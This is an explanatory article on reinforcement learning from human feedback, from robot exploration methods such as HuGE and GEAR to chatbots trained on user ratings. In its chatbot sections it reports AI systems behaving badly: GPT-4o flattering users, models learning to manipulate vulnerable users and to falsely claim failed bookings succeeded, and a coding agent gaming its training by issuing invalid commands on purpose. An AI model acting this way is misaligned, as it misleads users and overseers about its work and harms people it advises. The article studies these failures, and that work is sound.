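If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect where it starts, so the bonuses change every policy's total by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change can make a worse policy look best unless the developer knows more about the environment.

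A developer could therefore use raters' scores as the potential. If the raters overrate a state, the agent gets a bonus for entering it and loses the bonus when it leaves. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for agents that store an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state, adding the bonuses has the same effect as raising the initial estimates by Φ. The potential is then a first guess that experience gradually corrects, but its bias can still slow learning. If the initial estimates are too low, the time the agent needs to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

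This kind of shaping may also speed up learning only slightly in practice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports a small speedup for a humanoid robot, although the method was much less sensitive than ordinary shaping to the size of the bonuses.

### How Human Guided Exploration works

Torne and colleagues observe that a reward function both determines which behaviour is best and helps the agent find it. In Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), raters help only with the search. The developer specifies the goal as a state, such as the kitchen with all three doors open. The policy takes the current state and a goal as inputs, so the same network can pursue that state or any other.

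From the raters' comparisons of states that the agent has already visited, a neural network called the goal selector learns an estimated distance d(s, g) from state s to goal g. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula with minus signs, so that the state with the smaller distance is more likely to win:

probability that a rater says s₁ is closer = exp(−d(s₁, g)) / (exp(−d(s₁, g)) + exp(−d(s₂, g)))

This notation is from Balsells and colleagues. The formula in the original HuGE paper lacks the minus signs, which contradicts that paper's rule for choosing states.

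The agent then picks one of the visited states to return to, known as a breadcrumb. The probability of picking state s is proportional to

exp(−α × d(s, g))

where α sets how far to trust the goal selector. Suppose the agent has visited three states.

| State | Estimated distance | Chance with α = 0 | Chance with α = 1 | Chance with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper on the cabinet handle | 1 | 33% | 71% | 95% |
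| Gripper above the worktop | 2 | 33% | 26% | 5% |
| Gripper against the wall | 4 | 33% | 4% | 0.01% |

Always choosing the state with the smallest distance would be faster if the selector were right, but a single error could then keep sending the agent to the wrong place.

The policy now tries to reach the breadcrumb. When it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time, the agent takes random actions for a fixed number of steps. Random actions are much more likely to open the cabinet from the handle than from the starting position. The agent adds any new states to the list of possible breadcrumbs, so it gradually works its way towards the goal.

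The policy learns from these attempts by hindsight relabelling. Suppose the agent was heading for the cabinet handle but ended up beside the microwave. The attempt failed to reach the handle, but it is a correct example of how to reach the microwave. For each action in an attempt, the program takes a state that the agent reached later and stores the example "in this state, with that goal, take this action". An attempt of 100 steps contains up to 5,050 such examples, because the first action has 100 later states, the second has 99, and so on. Training then makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by maximising the sum of

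log π(action | state, goal reached later)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The raters' answers do not appear in this formula. If a rater wrongly says that the wall is closer to the goal than the handle is, the agent may go to the wall more often, but what it learns there is how to reach the wall.

Earlier methods used hindsight relabelling without a goal selector, and relied on the policy to generalise from the states it had reached to the goal. Torne and colleagues show how this fails on a simulated floor with nine rooms. The agent practised reaching the lower rooms, and when sent to an upper room it walked into the wall. A method that always returned to the least visited places found the right room, but only after exploring all the others.

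Learning from scratch takes too long on a physical robot, so the researchers first gave the robot five demonstrations. The policy imitates these, and the goal selector also learns from them, because later moments in a demonstration are usually closer to the goal than earlier ones. In the simulated kitchen, imitating five demonstrations alone left the robot an average distance of 11.38 from the goal, and adding HuGE reduced this to 0.87.

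### Training without returning the robot to its start

In HuGE, every attempt begins from a starting position. Balsells and colleagues removed this requirement in GEAR (Guided Exploration for Autonomous Reinforcement learning). When the robot reaches its goal, the starting position becomes the new goal, and the robot keeps practising in both directions.

A breadcrumb close to the goal may now be out of reach, for example if the robot has pushed a bowl into a corner and has never pushed one out. To rule out such states, a second model learns p(s, s′), which is high if the robot's records contain many attempts that went from states like s to states like s′. When the robot is in state s, the probability of choosing s′ is proportional to

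exp(−d(s′, g)) if p(s, s′) is at least ε, and 0 otherwise

If no state passes the threshold ε, the robot moves at random. The rule works because a policy trained by imitation can usually repeat a path that appears often in its training data.

In four simulated tasks without resets, GEAR learned faster than HuGE, which often chose breadcrumbs the robot couldn't reach. In a pushing task, the GEAR robot reached a much larger share of its breadcrumbs, even though it got a new one every five steps while the HuGE robot got only one per attempt. But the threshold needed tuning. In a navigation task, 5 worked better than 1, 10 or 20.

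The estimate of what is reachable also suits only some systems. Balsells and colleagues say it is valid for quasistatic systems, where movements are slow enough that momentum hardly matters. Their physical robot also needed a person to nudge the object out of a corner about once every 30 minutes.

### How HuGE compares with learning a reward

Torne and colleagues compared HuGE with other methods on six simulated tasks, with four runs of each. The table shows how far the agent was from the goal at the end of training. The units differ between tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

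| Task | HuGE | Reward model trained on comparisons | Hand-written reward | Hindsight relabelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 | 11.72 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 12.87 |

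HuGE finished closer to the goal than the reward model in every task. The difference is least certain in the kitchen, where the reward model's results had a standard deviation of 4.37, so some of its four runs probably came close to succeeding. The hand-written reward did better than HuGE in the maze, where that reward simply measured distance to the goal.

These results don't show that HuGE did better because it kept human error out of the policy. The raters were a program that answered each comparison using the hand-written reward, and the fourth column shows how the same standard learning algorithm did when given that reward directly. In the last four tasks, it did about as badly as with the reward model, so errors in learning from comparisons can't explain much of HuGE's advantage there. More likely explanations are better exploration and a way of training the policy that doesn't depend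 on a well-tuned reward.

The four rooms and the maze are better evidence for the argument. In both, the algorithm nearly reached the goal with the hand-written reward but ended much further away with the reward model, so something went wrong in learning the reward from comparisons. HuGE used the same kind of comparisons and got close to the goal.

### What the noise tests covered

In the four-room task, Torne and colleagues also tested raters who made mistakes, by adding random noise to each distance before the simulated rater compared the two states. For scale, the agent started about 1.6 from the goal. The centres of neighbouring rooms were about 0.5 apart, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 would make the rater choose the wrong one of two neighbouring rooms about 36% of the time. Agents took longer to learn as the noise increased, but the final policy was just as accurate.

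At a noise level of 1, the goal selector gave high scores to three separate areas, only one of which contained the goal. HuGE sent the agent to all three, so the policy learned to reach each one, including the right one. An agent rewarded for finding a high score might have settled in one of the wrong areas. The evidence for this contrast is a plot of the learned scores, not a training run.

Two tests gave the goal selector less information. In one, the simulated rater answered only if the two states' distances from the goal differed by at least a set amount. Even when this threshold was roughly the distance between neighbouring rooms, the agent made progress, though much more slowly. In the other, the researchers stopped training the goal selector when the agent entered a particular room. The agent still reached the goal room later, because the selector's estimates extended to places outside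 its training data and the agent also explored at random.

None of these tests introduced systematic error into the raters' feedback. Random error makes the goal selector less informative, so the agent chooses more evenly among the states it has visited. At worst, it explores as if it had no guidance, whereas a bias shared by the raters can make exploration worse than having no guidance.

Suppose raters look at a floor plan and judge distance in a straight line. They will think that a dead end just across the wall from the goal room is very close to the goal, and that a doorway on the real route is far away. If the goal selector learns a distance of 1 for the dead end and 6 for the doorway, an agent will choose the doorway about once in 150 attempts with α at 1, and about once in 3.3 million with α at 3. With no guidance, it would choose the doorway half the time.

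Torne and colleagues write that with incorrect or missing feedback, policy learning is "still convergent to the optimal solution". Every visited state keeps some chance of selection, so an agent with unlimited time might eventually find the route, but a robot that needs 3.3 million attempts to try the right doorway once will not find it.

The experiments with people do not settle the matter either. In the kitchen experiment, agents learned at least as well from volunteers as from the simulated rater. But the volunteers had first watched a video of a successful attempt and seen example questions, so they were unlikely to share a misunderstanding. Balsells and colleagues included questions with known answers and excluded crowd workers who did badly on them.

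### Other ways for bias to reach the policy

Even when exploration goes well, a badly specified goal can produce a bad policy. On physical robots, Torne and colleagues used small camera images as states, so the goal was an image too. The robot hand that seemed to grasp an object by blocking the camera's view would also match that camera's image of a successful grasp. Hindsight relabelling would teach the policy to reproduce that image, whether or not the hand was holding anything.

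A goal state also leaves out how the agent should reach it. The kitchen's state includes only the gripper and the doors. If the arm knocked a glass off the worktop on its way to the microwave, the attempt would still be used as a correct example of opening the microwave.

The program must also detect when the agent has arrived. This is easy with coordinates, because it can measure the distance between two states. For images, the researchers trained a classifier to judge whether two pictures came from nearby moments in an attempt, but it can confuse different situations that look alike. One of their robots learned to draw the letter U. They had no formula for measuring its success, so they asked two people to score the drawings from 0 to 10. Any bias the two shared would affect the reported results but not the training.

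Raters can also influence which route the policy learns. Suppose one route from a fork reaches the goal in 20 steps and another takes 40, but raters overrate the states along the longer route, so 90% of successful attempts follow it. All the successful attempts are valid examples of how to reach the goal, but a policy that imitates them will usually take the longer route. The raters' answers therefore affect the policy through the training data, even though they aren't part of the training formula.

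Imitating relabelled attempts can make an agent worse even when no raters are involved. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) show in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that each round of this training amounts to two steps. The first averages what the agent did in a given state across all its goals. The second makes an action more likely if it tends to lead to the current goal. The second step always helps, but it may not help enough to make up for the harm done by the averaging.

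For example, suppose an agent has two goals, G1 and G2, which come up equally often. Going left reaches G1 80% of the time and G2 the other 20%. Going right does the reverse. The agent already does the best it can by always going left for G1 and right for G2, so it succeeds 80% of the time. Now we relabel its attempts. Of all attempts, 40% went left and reached G1, while 10% went right and reached G1 by accident. The examples for G1 therefore show "left" 80% of the time and "right" 20%. A policy that imitates them will reach G1 with probability

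0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

so training has made a perfect policy worse. Neither more data nor a larger network would help, because the policy has learned the examples correctly.

In a similar example by Eysenbach and colleagues, one round of training reduced the reward by about 13%. They prove that repeated rounds can keep making a policy worse, and propose a normalised version of the method that is guaranteed to improve the policy under some assumptions. The problem is most likely when actions have uncertain results and the agent passes through the same states on the way to different goals. HuGE often sends agents through the same states to different breadcrumbs. HuGE still came close to the goal in all six simulated tasks, so the problem did not stop it from learning there. The problem may affect physical robots more, because objects slip and grasps fail by chance.

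### Combining human guidance with a task reward

If a reliable reward for success is available, the policy can learn from that reward and avoid the problems of imitation, while people help the agent find it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019) had people tell an agent to increase or decrease what it was doing, such as the force it applied. The agent changed its action immediately, and the policy learned from the task reward that followed. Corrections were larger while the policy was uncertain, measured by how much ten versions of its output disagreed.

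Wrong advice had little effect on the agent's final performance, whereas a method that learned only from corrections failed when more than 10% of them were wrong. In another test, the simulated adviser could fly a lunar lander but could not land it. The agent learned to land anyway, because the task reward penalised crashes. A policy that only imitated this adviser could not have learned to land.

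CueLearner needs less of the trainer's time because a model learns to give corrections, such as "more to the left", in the trainer's place. Schiavi and colleagues first train this model on corrections to random actions, then use it to correct the agent in every second episode, and switch it off after a fixed number of episodes. The policy learns from the task reward throughout, using both corrected and uncorrected episodes.

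The researchers tested this with simulated trainers on two tasks. In a billiards game that gave 1 point for each ball pocketed, 500 to 1,000 corrections reduced the training needed by about a third. Yes-or-no feedback required five times as many answers for the same speed-up. In the other task, a four-legged robot received 10 points for reaching a destination and lost 10 for a collision. It learned almost nothing without guidance, but 350 to 500 corrections were enough. However, a simple rule of heading for the destination worked about as well as guidance from full demonstrations, so this task did not require very sophisticated advice.

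A robot that explores on its own can also damage itself or its surroundings, which is one reason for people to take over during training. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat each takeover as a comparison in which the person prefers their own action to the one the robot was about to take. Unlike in HuGE, this preference directly affects the policy's training. Its weight depends on what the robot has learned from the task reward, and in each situation where a person took over, the target for the weight is

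1 / (1 + exp(−(value of the person's action − value of the policy's action)))

where an action's value is the robot's estimate of the future reward after taking it. If the estimates are 0.9 for the person's action and 0.4 for the policy's, the target is 0.62. If they are the other way round, it is 0.38. The person's influence therefore shrinks as the policy improves, but a preference that the robot's own experience contradicts still has some effect.

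Mo and colleagues trained a physical robot arm on three tasks and then tested it without human help. A model classified camera images as success or failure, and its output served as the task reward.

| Task | OHP-RL | Best other method | A method that ignores the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pushing a ball | 70% | 46% | 6% |
| Moving a sandbag | 68% | 66% | 4% |

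The task reward was essential. When the researchers removed it from their own method, success at pressing the bell fell from 100% to 34%.

They also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing a systematic error. In the sandbag task, people normally took over to move the arm near the path it should follow. In a second version, they always moved it to a safe area, which prevented damage but did not necessarily bring the robot closer to finishing. Success fell from 68% to 52%, and from 66% to 30% for a rival method that imitates people's corrections more directly. The task reward probably limited the effect of the unhelpful corrections but didn't remove it.

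People's errors can do more harm when their advice changes what a finished policy does. Schiavi and colleagues also used CueLearner this way, applying its learned corrections to each action after training had ended. This helped with a small problem. Rotating the four-legged robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees cut its success rate from 93% to 72%, and 500 corrections raised it to 82%. In a very different building, where the robot succeeded 68% of the time without help, the corrections made it worse. With no limit on how far they could change its direction, success fell to 61% and collisions rose from 4% to 21%. Corrections from a route-planning program raised success to 93% under the same conditions, so the problem was the learned advice.

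Sometimes, though, the purpose of the feedback is to change the policy. The robot originally passed obstacles on the left and right equally often, and the task reward was the same either way. After about 500 corrections from a trainer who preferred one side, it passed on that side 96% of the time and reached its destination at least as often as before. If those corrections had only guided exploration, the task reward would have given the robot no incentive to keep to that side.

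## When the agent is a chatbot and the raters are its users

Letting raters guide an agent is safest when something other than their ratings shows whether the agent succeeded. The kitchen robot can measure how far each door is open, but a chatbot that advises someone about a quarrel with their sister has nothing comparable to measure, and nobody may ever find out whether the advice was good. If the developer trains the chatbot on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up, then unlike in HuGE, those ratings define what counts as better, and any bias in them becomes part of the goal.

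Chatbot users also differ from the volunteers in the kitchen experiment, who had no stake in which picture won. Users are often rating an answer about themselves, from a model that has just read what they wrote and can adapt to it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

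OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree with users, to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals and that the update added one based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

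A small change in the mixture can be enough. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings favour the flattering one by 3 points. If the ratings have a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the candid answer's advantage is

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 3 = 1 − 4w

With w at 10%, the candid answer scores 0.6 higher than the flattering one. With w at 30%, it scores 0.2 lower, so training moves the model towards flattery even though the primary signal still has more than twice the weight.

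OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on measures such as thumbs up and thumbs down, so it shared the bias of the new training signal. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

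The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour or personality problems block a release even when the figures look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It did not say it would stop using ratings, and noted that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of these changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

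### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model is trained only to get good ratings. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and gave a thumbs up or down. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, trained the model to give well-rated answers more often and badly rated ones less often, then started the next round with the new model.

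They used four kinds of conversation, and the model learned a different bad habit in each:

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as return to drugs | Encouragement | To encourage it and leave out the risks |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
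| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To nudge the user into trying it |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds, and appeared again in models from Google's Gemma-2 family with up to 27 billion parameters.

Real users would not all reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the first kind of conversation, in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

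A small minority of gameable users is enough to make targeted encouragement the policy with the highest approval rate. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and approve of encouragement 100% of the time and of honest advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and never of encouragement. Honest advice for everyone gets an approval rate of 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 79.0%, and encouragement for everyone gets 2%. A model that encourages only the gameable users and gives everyone else honest advice gets 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 80.4%. The other 98% of users still receive honest advice, so their ratings do not penalise the behaviour. They would outvote the 2% in a majority vote, but a chatbot answers each user separately and the others never see that answer.

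Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, the first of which was to mix standard safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it raised the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was. They then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the veto worked well everywhere. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In the drug conversations, the veto removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that passed.

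Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original because the tests lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers wrote the users' tastes into the simulation. It shows that a model will learn in training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are. The researchers point out that paid annotators should be harder to exploit, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

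Later evidence from real products is milder but consistent with the simulation. OpenAI's update encouraged impulsive acts and negative emotions, as the simulated model had. OpenAI also found that the model's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was common. Memory supplies the kind of personal detail that the simulated model relied on to choose its targets. OpenAI did not say in either of its accounts whether the model treated vulnerable users differently.

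### Why more ratings would not remove the flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common flattery is and how people rate it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They gave 11 leading models three sets of prompts and counted how often the answers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Overall, the models did so 49% more often than people. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points, judging by the paper's charts.

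The second set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a third set, which included deception and forgery.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one felt 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

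Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality. They trusted the flattering model 6–9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made little difference. Telling people that the answer came from an AI lowered their opinion of the answer but did not reduce its influence on their view of the conflict.

The study was limited to a single reading or conversation per participant, and it measured what people said they intended to do, not what they later did. The forum's verdicts reflect the norms of its users. The study also had no neutral answer for comparison, because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement. But the difference in quality ratings, which is the finding that matters most for training, appeared in all three experiments.

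In the live conversations, the flattering chatbot's advantage was 0.46 points on a 7-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.66. A hundred times as many participants would narrow the interval to roughly 0.44 to 0.48 but would not move it towards zero, because the advantage reflects a shared bias rather than noise.

The other ways of combining feedback do not help much either. Methods that judge raters' reliability by how often they agree with each other would give more weight to people who like flattery if they are the majority. Reweighting the ratings to match the population would change little, because the effects held after adjusting for age, gender, personality and attitudes to AI. Even a rule like that of Community Notes, which requires approval from opposing camps, could fail, because a chatbot can tell each side of a quarrel that it is right and earn good ratings from both.

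Different raters might help, though. The problem is that a chatbot's users rate advice about their own conduct, and the sister in the quarrel never gets to rate it. The Reddit verdicts also pool ordinary people's judgements, but those people had no part in the conflict.

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction may have the same problem. If flattered people are more likely to come back, a developer who rewards a model for keeping its users will also reward flattery. Long-term measures would need to track something other than whether users return, such as whether they still think a month later that the advice was good.

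### What developers have gained from user feedback

User feedback also has advantages over paid annotation. It is free, comes from the people the product is for, and covers the tasks they actually bring. Several developers have trained on it and measured an improvement.

The best results come from programming, where users soon find out whether an answer works. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, which Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, use to explain the idea, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

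0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and the gain was that they had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a newly trained version as often as every five hours. In a trial with users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent test would be.

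Composer also learned two ways to cheat. The training system at first discarded any attempt in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because there was no penalty for code it didn't write. The developers noticed both and changed the reward. They argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users, who complain when their work doesn't get done. This argument is reasonable for code, but it doesn't extend to flattery, because flattered users have no reason to complain.

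Meta had more mixed results with its general chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart. Users do this for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and compared them in a live trial.

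| | Small weight on hearts | Larger weight on hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness, as scored by a reward model | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" (0.72% before) | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain is about 280 extra hearts per million messages, but both versions became less helpful and less safe by the reward models' scores. They also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. The heart predictor also gave lower scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

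Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the product a week or more later. The study by Cheng and colleagues makes this correlation look like weaker support for the choice, because flattery may increase both hearts and continued use.

Written replies contain more information than a heart. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classified messages in WildChat, a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found that 26.5% of users' messages were new attempts at a request with some feedback included. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use such replies without converting them into scores. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no" to the question of whether water is wet, the model answers "Yes, water is wet", and the user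 complains. The method shows the model the complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its original answer. The training signal for a word is

log(probability after seeing the reply / probability before)

If the complaint lowers the probability of the extra words from 60% to 6%, their signal is −2.30 and training discourages them. If the complaint raises the probability of "Yes" from 70% to 90%, its signal is +0.25.

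Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 logged conversations. Qwen3-8B's win rate on a benchmark of general requests rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its other scores also improved. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on that benchmark, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a hard test of mathematics and code. The benchmarks were not designed to detect flattery. The paper also shows that, under idealised assumptions, the method trains the model towards whatever the user wants. That helps someone who wants a one-word answer, but it would presumably also teach the model to agree with someone who wants agreement.

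### Whether ratings can guide training without setting its goal

The side effects were easiest to correct where developers could check the results, which suggests that checked outcomes should decide what the model learns. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) compared this approach with learning from users' reactions. A very small language model (0.6 billion parameters) worked through 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop and trained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Its exam score started at about 13 out of 100.

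When purchases were judged by the shop's own record of whether they matched the request, the score reached 63 after two weeks, and the only run that lasted a year was still at 61. When the model judged its own work after reading the user's comments, the score rose at first, then fell to 23 after two weeks. Separate year-long runs ended at 5.

Kongsilp also tried a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. The simulated users were often polite about failure, for example thanking the assistant warmly for trying and then leaving. One version of the model classified these messages as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night, having learned from one to three such messages. A more cautious version filtered out reactions that were not clear verdicts. Four of its five runs stayed at 53–60 for two weeks but fell to 9–22 by day 60, apparently because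 this version accepted too few examples.

Reading users' reactions more accurately cannot supply information that the users do not have. In a second test, simulated customers asked for changes to bookings and orders but could not see whether the assistant had made them. The cautious reader understood their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Training on the true outcome did not fully solve the problem either, because it lowered the overall score in this test.

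The models were tiny, the users were simulated, and most of what the shopping model learned was to complete a purchase at all. The experiment also did not test the arrangement closest to HuGE, in which users' comments guide the model's attempts and the true outcome determines what it learns. The model could try again after a bad reaction with the user's comment as a hint, but only in the runs where the true outcome did not determine what it learned.

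Such a combination should be possible for bookings, orders and much of programming. The user in Williams and colleagues' simulation could not see that the booking had failed, but the developer's records would show it. But booking records would not show that the assistant had talked someone out of a trip, and advice about a quarrel leaves no record to check, so the developer needs a trusted judge in such cases.

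A language model is the cheapest candidate, but *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives a reason for caution. In the study, models revised answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% and 26%. A strong language model then judged which revision was better in the cases where only the one made with the complaint had fixed the problem. It chose the fixed one only 34% of the time for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small model's.

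Users had noticed faults that the judge missed, so a developer who let such a judge overrule users would lose some of the most useful feedback. The exact figures are uncertain because another automated check decided whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations. The check agreed well with people on answers with deliberately inserted errors, and there the judge still picked the wrong revision or called a tie in 45% of the large model's cases.

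These results suggest using ratings to choose which conversations people review and basing the reward on the reviewers' verdicts, though none of the experiments tried this. The reviewers should see the user's complaint, since it may point to something they would overlook. They should also see conversations that users liked. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers flatter people into bad decisions and none of these draws a complaint. A team that reviews 1,000 complaints will find no such answers. If it replaces 300 of the complaints with answers chosen at random, it will find about 6. If such flattery is five times as common among answers with a thumbs up as among all answers, the team would find about 30 by choosing the 300 from those instead.

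The model would still pick up the reviewers' own biases, as it would from any trusted labels, and it could learn to mislead the reviewers. But it would have less information about them than about its users, and they would not be judging advice about their own lives.

Some developers already use separate tests, but only to decide whether to release a model. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before releasing it, and Han and colleagues recommend judging releases by both predicted hearts and checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. This can stop a bad model from reaching users, but the ratings still shape what the model learns. OpenAI's update also shows that a bad release can pass every test if none of them measures the problem. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer is already very helpful, so that a model could not gain hearts by being less helpful,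 but they did not test this.

Separation would be a mistake for some feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that only 47.9% of users' complaints called for a change that would suit everyone who asked the same question. The rest include cases where someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. No outcome or outside judge can show that this person is wrong about what they want to eat, so their feedback is the right objective for that conversation.

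## How much feedback is needed

Christiano and colleagues used about 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. To teach new behaviours, they used 900 comparisons for a backflip, 800 for moving forward on one leg, and 1,300 for keeping level with the other cars in Enduro.

Contractors spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours answering questions for each task. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers would have cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing. Christiano and colleagues therefore thought reducing the number of questions further would bring diminishing returns. This is less true when the raters have to be doctors or engineers.

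In Atari games, training on people's answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer answers from a program that knew the true score. If random flips caused the whole loss, the formula given earlier for close options would put the flip rate at about 11%. But Christiano and colleagues also suspected that contractors disagreed with one another, and that their uneven pace of work concentrated many answers in the same narrow part of a game. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. If so, more answers might not have helped.

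Feedback from people sometimes worked better than feedback from the program. People were asked to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and this guided the robot better than the hand-written bonus for staying upright. In Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. Each of these results with human feedback comes from a single training run.

### What later methods saved

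*PEBBLE* (2021) describes a method that taught the same one-legged robot to backflip from 50 comparisons instead of 900. Before anyone compares clips, the agent explores on its own, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The first clips then show varied behaviour, whereas clips of an untrained agent all show much the same flailing. The method also recalculates the rewards of all past experience whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can keep learning from old attempts.

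The drop from 900 to 50 probably exaggerates the improvement. In both cases the researchers were the raters, and neither group measured how good the backflips were or looked for the smallest number that would work. A more informative test used three walking and running tasks, with a program answering the questions. With 1,400 comparisons, the new method matched an agent trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method did not match its own true-reward agent, even with up to 2,100.

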